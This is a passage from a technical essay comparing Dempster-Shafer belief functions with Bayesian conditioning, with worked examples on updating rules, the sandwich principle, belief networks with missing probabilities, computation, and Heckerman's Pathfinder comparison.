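| W1 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.333–0.556 | 0.333–1 |
| W2 | 0–0.6 | 0.444–0.667 | 0–0.667 |

The gap comes from the 0.4 on {W2, W3}. Dempster's rule moves all of it to W2, as if everyone in that group had W2. But the whole group might have W3, and then the test rules them all out. If the 20 per cent who could have anything also all have W1, then every patient who passes the test has W1.

For a population of patients, the wider interval is therefore correct. The narrower one suits Shafer's coded messages. If a test rules out W3, the code under which the message means "W2 or W3" is still possible, and under that code the answer must be W2.

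### A formula for the bounds

Nobody has to search through all the compatible distributions, because Fagin and Halpern give the bounds in closed form, provided that Bel(B) is above zero:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not-A ∩ B)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not-A ∩ B)]

For W1, these are 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) and 0.5/(0.5 + 0). The lower formula holds because P(A | B) rises with the probability of A ∩ B and falls with the probability of not-A ∩ B, so it is lowest when the first is at its minimum and the second at its maximum. One compatible distribution achieves both. It assigns each mass to a world in not-A ∩ B if the focal set contains one, otherwise to a world outside B if the set contains one, and to a world in A ∩ B only if the set contains neither.

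The formula had already appeared in several places, including Dempster's 1967 article, where Fagin and Halpern found it "lost in a welter of notation". Their new result was that the updated bounds always form a belief function. This is not obvious, because the lower bounds of an arbitrary set of distributions may not form one. In the example, the updated mass function has 0.333 on {W1} and 0.667 on {W1, W2}, so the belief in {W2} is 0.

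Fagin and Halpern also explain what Dempster conditioning assumes when the masses describe a random process. In this process, chance picks a focal set with probability equal to its mass, and an unknown mechanism then picks a world from that set. Dempster's answer is correct if the mechanism picks a world in B whenever the set contains one. Fagin and Halpern thought this assumption somewhat unnatural. If every focal set lies entirely inside or entirely outside B, the assumption makes no difference and the two rules agree.

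### Kyburg's inclusion theorem

Kyburg proves that Dempster's interval always lies within the interval from conditioning every distribution. Dempster's plausibility for A is the highest probability of A ∩ B divided by the highest probability of B, and different distributions may supply the two. Some distribution R gives A ∩ B its highest probability. R(B) is at most the highest probability of B, so R(A ∩ B)/R(B) is at least Dempster's plausibility. The upper Bayesian bound is therefore at least that large too. The same argument applied to not-A shows that the lower Bayesian bound is no higher than Dempster's.

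In the example, R can be (0.5, 0, 0.5), which assigns "not W3" a probability of 0.5. Updating R on "not W3" therefore divides the 0.5 for W1 by 0.5, while Dempster's rule divides it by 0.9.

Kyburg questioned whether the extra precision was an advantage. In his example, an urn contains iron balls, some white and some magnetic. Exactly 10 per cent are white and not magnetic, and between 20 and 40 per cent are white and magnetic. Someone draws a white ball and offers a ticket for 75 cents that pays a dollar if the ball is magnetic. Dempster conditioning gives "magnetic" a probability of exactly 0.8, so its user should buy. Conditioning every distribution gives a range from 20/30 to 40/50, or 0.667 to 0.8, so the ticket could be worth 8 cents less than its price. (Kyburg prints 0.5 as the lower end, but his table of masses gives 0.667.)

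More generally, a decision is admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Every decision that is admissible after Dempster's update is also admissible after the Bayesian one, because Dempster's update keeps only a subset of the distributions that the Bayesian update keeps. Dempster's rule helps only when it leaves one admissible decision and the Bayesian update leaves several. Kyburg doubted that a rule for weighing evidence should narrow the choice of decisions, which could instead be left to a separate decision rule.

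He also gave an example in which the narrower answer is more appealing. In some area, 70 per cent of soft berries and 60 per cent of red berries are good to eat. Dempster's rule puts the chance that a soft red berry is good at 0.42/0.54, or 0.78. The percentages alone allow any value from 0 to 1, since the soft red berries might be the only poisonous kind. Kyburg showed that 0.78 is the Bayesian answer if half of all berries are good and if softness and redness are independent among the good berries and among the bad ones.

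The result depends heavily on the premise that half of all berries are good. If 80 per cent are good and the independence still holds, soft berries and red berries are both less likely than average to be good, and the probability that a soft red berry is good falls to 0.47.

### Uncertain evidence as certain evidence

The theorem covers evidence that establishes B with certainty. Kyburg extended it by showing how to replace uncertain evidence with a certain observation on a larger frame. For example, suppose someone looks at a barn in bad light and assigns a mass of 0.8 to "there is a squirrel on the roof". Kyburg replaces this with the proposition that there seems to be a squirrel on the roof, which the observer knows for certain.

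The earlier example of a second source that supports "W1 or W2" to degree 0.5 shows how the construction works:

1. Split each world into two versions, one in which the source makes its report and one in which it does not.
2. Divide each original mass in half. One half goes to both versions of every world in its focal set, because the source might report this whatever the truth.
3. The other half goes to the same worlds, but without the version of W3 in which the source makes its report.
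4. Apply Dempster conditioning to the fact that the source made the report.

Before rescaling, the 0.4 on {W2, W3} splits into 0.2 on {W2, W3} and 0.2 on {W2}. Half of the 0.1 on {W3} falls on the empty set and is discarded. These are the same products that Dempster's rule gave when it combined the two sources. Kyburg has a similar construction for Jeffrey's rule, and concludes that Dempster's interval also lies inside the Bayesian one when the evidence is uncertain.

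That conclusion depends on how the Bayesian uses the evidence. On the larger frame, some compatible distributions give the report almost no probability, so the Bayesian bounds for every disease are 0 and 1, which contain any interval. The comparison is more informative if the Bayesian multiplies each compatible distribution by the likelihood (1, 1, 0.5) and rescales. W3 then has a probability between 0.053 and 0.538, and this range contains Dempster's interval of 0.053 to 0.368 by the same argument as before. But if the Bayesian uses Jeffrey's rule to set the probability of "W1 or W2" to 0.5, every distribution gives W3 a probability of 0.5, which is outside Dempster's interval.

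Pearl raised a related objection to Fagin and Halpern's rule, which does not say what to do with uncertain evidence. A natural extension would average the updated beliefs, weighting each by the mass on the corresponding report. If a source gave 0.5 to A and 0.5 to not-A, the updated belief in A would then be 0.5, whatever it was before. That is acceptable if the source is giving a new probability for A, as in Jeffrey's rule, but if it is only adding evidence, an evenly balanced report should leave the belief unchanged.

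### Order and width

Fagin and Halpern's rule can give different answers when the same information arrives in different steps. Suppose Ann and Bob each hold a quarter of the tickets in a raffle, and Carol and Dave hold the other half in unknown shares. If we learn at once that neither Carol nor Dave won, the probability that Ann won should be exactly 1/2, and the rule gives that answer.

Now suppose the news comes in two parts, first that Dave did not win and then that Carol did not. After the first part, Ann's probability lies between 1/4 (if Carol held the whole half) and 1/2 (if Dave did), and so does Bob's. The two probabilities are always equal, but a list of bounds doesn't record that. The bounds allow a distribution that gives Ann 1/4 and Bob 1/2, which is inconsistent with the tickets. Applying the formula again after the news about Carol therefore gives Ann an interval from 1/3 to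 2/3. Fagin and Halpern use the same family, in which two worlds have equal probabilities between 1/4 and 1/2, to show how bounds lose information.

In 1992, the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray derived an explicit formula for the updated masses and obtained from it Fagin and Halpern's result that the updated bounds form a belief function. He also proved that these bounds no longer determine the updated set of distributions unless the original masses satisfy stringent conditions. An analyst can avoid this problem by keeping the original mass function and conditioning it on everything learned so far each time new evidence arrives.

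Dempster conditioning avoids this difficulty because the order of updates never matters. Shafer was unsure that this counted in its favour. Under a protocol, each new state of knowledge is a more specific version of the last, so the question of reversing the order never comes up. He called the fact that order makes no difference in ordinary probability "more a curious accident than a basic principle". The raffle shows a different problem, though, because the news there does arrive in a possible sequence and the second step still gives a needlessly vague answer.

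The other drawback of Fagin and Halpern's rule is that it can produce very wide probability intervals. Suppose a test is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy ones, and nobody knows how common the illness is. After a positive result, the probability of illness could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the prior could be. Ten independent positive results multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, but a prior of one in a trillion still gives a probability below half a per cent. Gong and Meng prove that, without prior information, updating by this rule yields no information, however strong the data.

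Dempster's rule can still update beliefs when the prior is vacuous. If the analyst represents the positive result by the nested mass function with the right likelihood ratio, that function assigns 0.889 to "ill", and combining it with the vacuous prior leaves this value unchanged. But 0.889 measures only the support from one test. If one person in a thousand has the illness, the probability of illness after a positive result is only 0.9 per cent.

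Kyburg thought that Dempster had preferred his own rule because a Bayesian with no prior information gets no useful results without restricting the family of priors. In Kyburg's view, expert systems need not start from nothing, and even rough knowledge helps. If between 1 and 10 per cent of people have the illness, the probability that someone who tests positive has it is between 8 and 50 per cent. Pearl agreed that the Bayesian bounds are often too broad to be informative, but thought they could show where a knowledge base is incomplete.

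### Mary's sandwich

Dempster's rule has a different drawback, which Pearl illustrated with a story. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and promises Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he will toss a fair coin and say "ham" on heads and "turkey" on tails. Paul doesn't care what is in the sandwich, since his chance of winning is 50 per cent either way. Mary tells him that his belief in winning is zero, and that it would rise to 1/2 if he let her tell him what she had made.

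The belief functions support Mary's view. Paul's evidence is the coin, so {heads and ham, heads and turkey} and {tails and ham, tails and turkey} each have a mass of 0.5. Paul wins with heads and ham or with tails and turkey. Neither focal set guarantees a win, so his belief in winning is 0. If he learns it is ham, the sets shrink to {heads and ham} and {tails and ham}, and his belief in winning becomes 0.5. It also becomes 0.5 if he learns it is turkey. No mass is in conflict, so the rescaling step does not cause the change from 0 to 0.5.

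Paul's beliefs break what Pearl called the sandwich principle, which requires a person's present belief to lie between what they would believe on learning B and on learning not-B. Pearl's argument about Art and the guard applied this principle. He linked it to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle about actions, under which someone who would choose the same action after every possible outcome of an experiment should choose it without running the experiment. A person who acted on Mary's numbers would pay for useless information, and could raise their belief in winning by confirming that somebody had looked inside the sandwich, or just by imagining the possible answers.

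Fagin and Halpern show that their rule avoids this defect. If every compatible distribution gives A a probability of at least α after learning B and at least α after learning not-B, then every compatible distribution also gives A at least α beforehand, because the earlier probability is a weighted average of the two later ones.

But their approach does not give Paul a 50 per cent chance either. In some of the compatible distributions, the coin lands on heads exactly when the sandwich is turkey, so his chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. Paul knows that the coin and the sandwich are independent, so his chance is exactly 1/2. Pearl pointed out that no belief function can represent that knowledge while expressing complete ignorance about the sandwich.

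### Replies to the sandwich principle

Smets denied that the principle should guide reasoning and offered counterexamples, which Pearl describes in his rejoinder. In one, three potential killers each independently choose a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8. Someone selects one of the three, but you do not know how. If you knew who the killer was, your belief in a gun would be 0.2. If you don't, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, because a gun is certain only if all three chose guns. Smets defended 0.008 by supposing that a person who loves knives might pick the killer after seeing the weapons.

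Pearl replied with a variation in which someone uses an undisclosed but non-random strategy to choose the killer before anyone chooses a weapon. Nobody can then select a killer for his weapon, so 0.2 is clearly right. Pearl asked whether Smets's model could express this. As with the sandwich, the missing information is a statement of independence, which the masses cannot represent.

Another of Smets's examples concerned King David's decision whether to pursue Bath-Sheba. Statistics on earlier kings favored one choice among both charismatic and uncharismatic kings, but the opposite choice when the two classes were combined. Pearl thought this irrelevant because the kings' actions and their charisma were connected in those records. Savage's principle applies only if the choice does not affect the outcome of the experiment.

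Shafer objected that the sandwich principle relies on conditioning, which he considered meaningless outside probability. Even within probability, he found the principle compelling only under a protocol in which the next piece of news must be either B or not-B. If people might learn many other things instead, what they would believe after learning B or not-B matters less. This limit is reasonable, but it does not rule out Pearl's example, in which Mary offers to say only "ham" or "turkey". Shafer also replied that, when the probabilities are incomplete, even such a protocol does not guarantee an unbiased choice of information.

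Nic Wilson, in *How Much Do You Believe*, another reply in the same 1992 discussion, argued that measures of belief should not have to obey the principle and observed that bounds on probabilities break it. Pearl accepted this and proposed a weaker version that bounds do obey, in which the interval before the news must lie between the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound possible after it. The three prisoners puzzle shows that belief functions updated by Dempster's rule can violate even this weaker version.

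The dispute produced some agreement. Smets conceded that using belief functions and Dempster's rule blindly "can be very dangerous indeed". He repeated the warning in a later overview, citing Pearl's article.

### Combination in place of conditioning

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had found a more basic fault a decade earlier. In *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (1981), he welcomed the idea that a person who knows nothing about a bent coin can give heads a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. But he objected to Shafer's second innovation, replacing conditioning with a rule for combining separate items of evidence.

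His main example involves two measuring instruments whose errors may be correlated. The readings from either instrument alone provide no information about the correlation, so each set yields a vacuous mass function, and Dempster's rule combines the two into another vacuous mass function. All the information about the correlation is in the relationship between the two sets of readings, which this method ignores. A Bayesian instead conditions on the first set and then calculates the probability of the second given the first.

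A smaller case makes the loss easier to see. Two coins each land heads half the time, but they are rigged either to always match or to always differ. Seeing only one of the coins land heads doesn't help to tell which, because that is equally likely under either arrangement. Seeing both land heads proves that they match.

Splitting the data can also create apparent evidence. An analyst could compute many summaries of one series of tosses, such as the share of heads in every second toss, in every third toss, or in the first ten. Each summary yields a slightly different mass function, and combining them all would produce more and more "conflict" even though the data have not changed. Bayesians avoid this because conditioning on a summary that adds nothing to what they already know has no effect.

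Shafer's requirement that items of evidence be distinct excludes both cases. Seidenfeld objected that the theory provides no general test of distinctness, whereas a probability model shows whether two observations are independent. Someone who puts the hypotheses and both tosses into one frame and conditions on the tosses concludes that the rigged coins match, but they must first specify how the tosses depend on each other.

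### Dilation and sure loss

Conditioning every distribution also has a strange consequence, called dilation, in which the interval for an event can become wider whatever is observed. In an example from Gong and Meng, a clinical trial uses a fair random draw to decide which of two patients, Oreta and Tang, gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. Before the draw, the chance that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2, by symmetry. Once the assignment is known, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 1, whichever treatment Oreta got.

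This happens because one treatment might be far better than the other. The draw gives Oreta the better treatment half the time, so her chances are precise even though nobody knows how the treatments compare. Once she knows which one she has, her chances depend on how the two compare. She has lost no knowledge, but the symmetry that gave her a precise number no longer applies. Similarly, the prisoner Art's risk goes from exactly 1/3 to an interval of 0 to 1/2, whichever name the guard gives.

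Gong and Meng contrast dilation with two other effects. Contraction narrows the interval whatever the answer, as when Paul's interval of 0 to 1 becomes exactly 1/2. A sure loss puts the new interval entirely on one side of the old one whatever the answer, as when Dempster conditioning moves Art's probability from 1/3 to 1/2. Dempster conditioning can cause both effects, but conditioning every distribution cannot cause a sure loss, by the averaging argument that Fagin and Halpern used.

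None of these effects occurs with a complete probability model. Gong and Meng trace them to the extra assumptions each rule makes to fill the gaps in an incomplete model. They find the same cause behind Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment does better than its rival in every subgroup of patients but worse overall. They prove that the paradox is equivalent to pooling the subgroups with a pair of rules that cause a sure loss.

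A puzzle from the statistician Andrew Gelman shows how Dempster's rule can produce an unjustified exact probability when the prior is incomplete. The world's greatest boxer will fight the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody knows anything about who would win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events reports only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster conditioning gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2, although the coin toss has no bearing on the fight. Conditioning each distribution consistent with the prior information leaves the boxer's probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

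The masses here have the same structure as those in Pearl's story, with the fight in place of the sandwich. If we add that the coin is independent of everything else, Paul gets exactly 1/2 and the boxer's chance remains completely unknown.

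## Belief functions inside inference networks, and how they performed

An expert system links many questions, so its designer needs a way to write a rule such as "if A then B" as a mass function. The usual method treats the rule as evidence about A and B together. A rule of strength 0.9 puts a mass of 0.9 on the set of all combinations except "A and not-B", which the rule excludes. The other 0.1 stays on the whole frame, for the cases in which the rule does not apply.

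Suppose a system has two rules, "if A then B" with strength 0.9 and "if not-A then B" with strength 0.7, and no information about A. Dempster's rule treats the two rules as independent and gives four products.

| Rules that apply | Mass | What follows about B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.63 | B is true |
| Only "if A then B" | 0.27 | B is true if A is true |
| Only "if not-A then B" | 0.07 | B is true if A is false |
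| Neither | 0.03 | Nothing |

The belief in B is therefore only 0.63. But A must be either true or false, and B has support of at least 0.7 in both cases. If the strengths are conditional probabilities, B has a probability of at least 0.7 whatever the probability of A.

The shortfall disappears when every probability in the network is specified. In the gallstone network, pain occurs with probability 0.8 if there is a stone and 0.3 if there is none. The designer turns the first figure into a mass of 0.8 on "if stone, then pain" and 0.2 on "if stone, then no pain", and treats the second the same way. Combining the two mass functions puts 0.24 on "pain in any case", 0.56 on "pain exactly if there is a stone", 0.06 on "pain exactly if there is no stone" and 0.14 on "no pain in any case".

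The prior probability of a stone, 0.2, then narrows each of these sets to single combinations. "Stone and pain" receives 0.2 × (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.16, and "no stone and pain" receives 0.8 × (0.24 + 0.06) = 0.24. The total for pain is 0.40, the same as in the Bayesian network. Shenoy (2022) proves in *Making Inferences in Incomplete Bayesian Networks* that this agreement holds for any prior and any table of conditional probabilities. Without the prior, however, pain has a belief of 0.24 and a plausibility of 0.86, although every prior gives it a probability between 0.3 and 0.8.

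### Conditional embedding

The general version of this method is Smets's "conditional embedding". It takes a mass function for Y that holds only if X is x, and replaces each focal set b with "if X is x, then Y is in b", keeping the same mass. The result gives no information about X by itself, and learning that X is x gives back the original mass function. Both properties seem reasonable, but other joint mass functions also have them.

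In *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions*, a workshop paper from the late 1980s with a later online date, Black and Laskey (2013) showed this with their own travel plans. They have a belief of 0.3 that the workshop will accept their paper and 0.2 that it will reject it, with 0.5 uncommitted. Their belief that their company will pay their expenses is 0.8 if the paper is accepted and 0.5 if it is rejected, with the rest uncommitted in both cases.

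They found three joint mass functions that fit all of these numbers. The functions differ in how often both links hold, in which case the company pays whatever the workshop decides.

| How the two links are related | Mass on "pays in any case" | Belief in payment, no information on acceptance | Belief in payment, with the partial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hold together as often as possible | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
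| They are independent (conditional embedding) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| They hold together as rarely as possible | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Black and Laskey preferred the top row, because someone with a belief of at least 0.5 in either case should have a belief of at least 0.5 overall. But their construction for that row works only if the focal sets of each conditional mass function are nested. They admitted they did not really understand what it means for two such links to be "independent". Shafer had explained single items of evidence with stories such as the coded messages, and they thought links between hypotheses needed their own stories.

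A Bayesian network relies on the fact that any joint distribution splits into a prior and a table of conditional probabilities. Belief functions do not always split this way. In *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data*, Kłopotek (2018) defines a conditional belief function as any function that gives back the joint belief function when combined with the marginal by Dempster's rule. Kłopotek notes that the same joint can have several such conditionals, and that some of their masses can be negative.

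A small example shows how a negative mass arises. A source's report means either "A and B" or "not-B", each with probability 0.5. For A alone, this gives a mass of 0.5 on A and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The only function that recovers the report when combined with these masses puts 0.5 on "A and B", 1 on "not-B" and −0.5 on "A and not-B". An expert could not be expected to supply such numbers.

Kłopotek (2017) also reviewed others' network schemes in *Independence, Conditionality and Structure of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*. He concluded that Smets's directed graphs cannot capture the independence relations of a Bayesian network. Shenoy and Shafer's networks can reproduce a Bayesian network's factorization, although they saw no need to represent independence as such.

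### The argument on the UAI mailing list

In June 1999, members of the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) mailing list argued at length about the consequences of conditional embedding, in a thread titled "Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions". Rolf Haenni (1999), a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, offered an example of what Bayesians miss by insisting on priors. If R has probability 0.9 given Q and 0.8 given not-Q, and nobody knows anything about Q, belief functions still give R a belief of 0.72 and a plausibility of 0.98. Ross Shachter asked how the belief could be below 0.8 or the plausibility above 0.9.

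Haenni answered that each probability stands for a hidden condition. Q implies R if a condition A1 holds, which has probability 0.9, and not-Q implies R if A2 holds, which has probability 0.8. With probability 0.72 both hold and R must be true. With probability 0.02 neither holds and R must be false. A1 alone holds with probability 0.18 and A2 alone with probability 0.08, and in these cases he thought nothing could be concluded about R.

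Jonathan Weiss (1999) replied that we can draw a conclusion from those cases taken together. Let p be the unknown probability of Q. If only A1 holds, R is true exactly when Q is true, which has probability p. If only A2 holds, R is true exactly when Q is false, which has probability 1 − p. The total probability of R is 0.72 + 0.18p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p, which is between 0.8 and 0.9 for any p.

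Weiss assumed that Q is independent of the hidden conditions. For R to have a probability of only 0.72, Q would have to be false whenever A1 holds alone and true whenever A2 holds alone. The masses allow this strange coincidence because they cannot represent the independence, just as they could not for Paul's coin and Mary's sandwich.

Laskey (1999) said that a colleague, Anne Martin, had named the effect "leaky belief" because some of the belief seemed to leak out and nobody could say where it went. Depending on how A1 and A2 were assumed to be related, the interval from belief to plausibility for R ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 at its widest to 0.8 to 0.9 at its narrowest. The narrowest interval, which was the right one, came from assuming that A1 and A2 hold together as often as possible, but she could never extend the idea to more complex cases.

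Suppose Q, whose probability is unknown, determines which pack a card comes from. If Q is true, the card is equally likely to be a heart or a diamond. If Q is false, it is equally likely to be a club or a spade. "Heart or club" then has probability 1/2, and so does "heart or spade", but the probability of a heart is unknown because it depends on the probability of Q. This is Pearl's earlier case of two events with probability 1/2 and an unknown relation, so no belief function has the right bounds, whatever relation its author assumes between the links.

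Russell Almond (1999), in *Conditional Belief and Local Independence*, suggested that the modeller should state directly what to believe about R when Q is unknown. In Haenni's example, this would add a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.9. Almond wrote that the independence assumption implicit in Smets's rule had surprised many people, and that the rule seemed to work if users specified a conditional belief for every set of values of Q, including "Q or not-Q".

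Pearl (1999) defended 0.72 as a probability of necessity, which is what the manager of the building project wanted. Pearl explained that if R is a class in a school timetable, a teacher's chance of getting it would lie between 0.8 and 0.9, while the chance of having to teach it because no other timetable is possible would be 0.72.

Kevin Van Horn (1999), in *Advantages of belief functions and Bayesian probability theory*, added that having many belief functions for one conditional probability is an advantage only if some problem needs them. In his closing message, Haenni still listed whether 0.72 and 0.98 are reasonable among the open questions. Weiss's calculation answers the question of how probable R is.

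### Bayesian networks with missing numbers

Prakash Shenoy, who had worked with Shafer on networks of belief functions, still presents the wider interval as an advantage. His example is the Chest Clinic, a Bayesian network that Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published in 1988. It links a visit to Asia to tuberculosis, smoking to lung cancer and bronchitis, and these diseases to an X-ray result and shortness of breath. Tuberculosis has probability 0.05 after a visit to Asia and 0.01 otherwise.

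Shenoy (2025), in *Graphical Belief Function Models*, compares four treatments of the share of patients who have visited Asia.

| Share who visited Asia | Probability of tuberculosis |
|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Unknown, so set to 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Unknown, so try every value from 0 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Unknown, so omit it and use belief functions | 0.0005 to 0.0595 |

Shenoy objects to the equal probabilities because they give a single figure that hides the fact that information is missing. Here that figure is also more than double the correct one. He thinks the interval from trying every value is also incorrect, because each trial assumes the share is fully known.

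That second objection is hard to accept. The clinic's rate of tuberculosis is an average of 0.05 and 0.01, weighted by the shares of patients who have and haven't visited Asia, so it cannot be 0.0005 even if those shares are unknown. The figure 0.0005 is 0.05 × 0.01, the same leak as in Haenni's example. A different joint mass function avoids it, with 0.01 on "tuberculosis in any case", 0.95 on "no tuberculosis in any case" and 0.04 on "tuberculosis exactly if the patient visited Asia". It gives the interval 0.01 to 0.05, which narrows to 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.014 if the share of patients who visited Asia is later found to be 0.1.

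In 2022 Shenoy also ran the whole network. With every input specified, the belief functions gave the same probabilities as Bayesian software, which were 0.0104 for tuberculosis (with the share of visitors at 0.01), 0.055 for lung cancer and 0.55 for bronchitis. When he removed five of the inputs, the results became intervals of 0 to 1 for tuberculosis, 0.001 to 0.109 for lung cancer and 0.18 to 0.72 for bronchitis.

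The last two intervals are what conditional embedding produces when the share of smokers is missing. Lung cancer has probability 0.10 in smokers and 0.01 in others, so the true range is 0.01 to 0.10. The bronchitis figures fit rates of 0.6 in smokers and 0.3 in others, which would limit the true range to 0.3 to 0.6. (The complete version of the network has 0.8 for smokers, so Shenoy seems to have changed that figure between the runs.)

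Shenoy's practical argument is stronger. If many probabilities are missing, trying every combination of values takes too long, whereas belief functions give an interval in one run. Before anyone enters observations, that interval is too wide, but it contains the answer for every possible value of the missing probabilities.

After an observation, the belief and plausibility from a network with no prior may not bound the correct probability. If the gallstone network has no prior and the patient reports pain, the 0.14 on "no pain in any case" becomes impossible, so Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest. A gallstone then has a belief of 0.56/0.86 = 0.65 and a plausibility of 0.80/0.86 = 0.93. With the original prior of 0.2, the correct probability is 0.4, far below this interval. Shenoy's summary, that incomplete networks yield upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of interest,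 therefore fails in diagnosis, where the user always enters observations. The plausibilities of "stone" and "no stone" do keep the correct ratio of 8 to 3, so adding the prior later still gives 0.4.

The 2025 version puts more emphasis on the conditions for building such models. A conditional mass function must give no information about the variables it conditions on, and it must be distinct from the evidence about them. Shenoy worked out this definition with Radim Jiroušek and Václav Kratochvíl in 2023. The network may also consist of undirected links, including loops. Bayesian networks do not allow these, and Paaß had handled them by sampling.

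### Computing the answers

The Chest Clinic has eight yes-or-no variables, which give 256 combinations of answers, and a mass function on those combinations could have about 10⁷⁷ focal sets. With that many, it would be infeasible to combine all the evidence first and then find the belief in lung cancer, so a practical system has to avoid building the joint mass function.

Shenoy and Shafer found a method of inference in networks that works for both probabilities and belief functions. It needs two operations, combination and marginalization. Combination merges two pieces of knowledge, by multiplying tables for probabilities and by Dempster's rule for belief functions. Marginalization removes a variable that is no longer of interest. For probabilities, this means summing the table over the variable's values. For belief functions, it means deleting the variable from every focal set and adding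 the masses of sets that have become identical.

Kłopotek sets out the conditions that the operations must satisfy:

- The order of combination does not matter.
- Removing variables in stages gives the same result as removing them together.
- If a variable occurs in only one of two pieces of knowledge, it can be removed from that piece before the two are combined.

The last condition reduces the computation, much as a(b + c) takes fewer multiplications than ab + ac. The rule that conditions every compatible distribution does not fit this scheme, because its results can depend on the order of the evidence, as in the raffle.

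Shenoy illustrates the procedure with a problem from a 1995 book by Almond, in which a ship's captain wants to know how many days late the ship will arrive. The delay is the sum of a delay in port and a delay at sea. These depend on loading, maintenance, the weather and repairs, and the network also includes a forecast that is 80 per cent reliable. Loading affects only the delay in port, so the program combines the two pieces of knowledge that involve loading and then removes it. It next removes the weather, repairs, maintenance and the forecast, and finally the two partial delays, leaving only the arrival delay. After the plausibility transform, delays of one, two and three days each have a probability of about 0.24, and a delay of zero days has a probability of 0.15.

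Finding the probabilities of another variable would repeat much of this work, so the program stores the intermediate results in a "join tree", whose nodes are groups of variables. Each node combines the messages from its neighbours with its own information, removes the variables that the next node does not need, and passes on the result as a new message. Querying a different variable then requires new messages along only some of the branches.

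Even so, a single group can require a lot of computation. Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter (2017), in *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis*, report that worst-case computation grows in proportion to n for a Bayesian network and to 2ⁿ for belief functions, where n is the number of joint states in the largest group. Two yes-or-no variables have 4 joint states and 15 possible focal sets. Four variables have 16 states and 65,535 sets, and five have 32 states and more than four billion sets.

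The amount of computation depends on how many sets receive mass, which depends on the order of combination. Consider a symptom with five possible yes-or-no causes, whose table has 32 rows. Combining the 32 embedded rows first gives 2³² focal sets, one for each way of assigning "symptom" or "no symptom" to the rows. Starting with a complete prior over the causes and adding the rows one at a time never requires more than 64. But an analyst who has a complete prior could just as well use the Bayesian network, and the reduction is unavailable in the incomplete networks for which Shenoy recommends belief functions. Finding the order that requires the least computation is a hard problem, so programs use rules of thumb, such as next removing the variable that requires the smallest combination.

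Some large problems are still feasible. Haenni and Norbert Lehmann devised a communication network of 29 nodes and 44 links, each of which works with probability 0.9. Two more stations, A and B, each connect to it by a link that works with probability 0.8. Shenoy's software gives a belief of 0.638 that A can reach B. This is just below 0.64, the probability that both outer links work, so the network between them hardly ever fails. An engineer wants the probability of a proof here, because A can reach B only if some chain of links works.

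Eliciting the numbers also takes effort. In *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, John Lemmer argued that belief functions should be much harder to elicit than probabilities, because there are many more of them and "their meaning is even less intuitive than the meaning of probabilities". Verbert and colleagues make a similar point using the example of a fault and a symptom that each have two states. A Bayesian needs four conditional probabilities to link them, while a full mass function may need 15 masses.

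Khakzad (2019), in *System safety assessment under epistemic uncertainty*, attributes the limited use of the theory in safety engineering to such difficulties, the lack of efficient algorithms, and the odd results of Dempster's rule. Following earlier work by Christophe Simon and colleagues, he processes the masses in ordinary Bayesian network software by making each focal set a state of its node, so that a component can be "up", "down" or "up or down". The analyst must then also specify what follows from "up or down", which is the information that Almond wanted modellers to add.

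One of Khakzad's objections to Dempster's rule depends on how he interprets the experts' intervals. One expert puts the probability that a system is down between 0.1 and 0.3, and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. Dempster's rule gives 0.22 to 0.30, which lies inside the first expert's interval although both experts count equally. If the intervals are estimates of one unknown probability, this result is strange. If they are treated as evidence, the first report favours "up" by 3 to 1 and the second favours "down" by only 7 to 6, so "up" should come out well ahead.

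### The Pathfinder test

The best-known direct comparison comes from Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases from tissue samples. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; originally from 1988) describes how it came about. Heckerman's group at Stanford University first built the program with a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, which was popular there at the time. They then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist who was testing it. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

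Heckerman then compared three methods formally. All three used the same prior probabilities for 51 diseases and the same probabilities of each observation given each disease.

- "Simple Bayes" multiplies the prior by the likelihoods, on the assumption that observations are independent given the disease.
- "Odds-likelihood" updates the odds of each disease separately. It also assumes that observations are independent given that the patient does not have the disease.
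- "Naive Dempster-Shafer" gives each disease its own frame, "this disease" or "not this disease". Each observation puts a mass on "this disease" equal to the disease's probability after that observation alone, and Dempster's rule combines the masses.

Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other hospitals had referred to the pathologist, each with a different diagnosis. A trainee examined the slides and entered the features. The pathologist saw only the list of features and wrote down his own probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the three methods' answers in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it matched his beliefs, and gave his probabilities again. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the pathologist found the features confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a score of zero.

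Heckerman also estimated how much the errors would matter to a patient. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, but mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can reduce the chance of a cure from 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. The pathologist expressed each possible error as the risk of immediate, painless death that he would accept to avoid it. Heckerman measured these risks in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death, and weighted the cases by how common each disease is.

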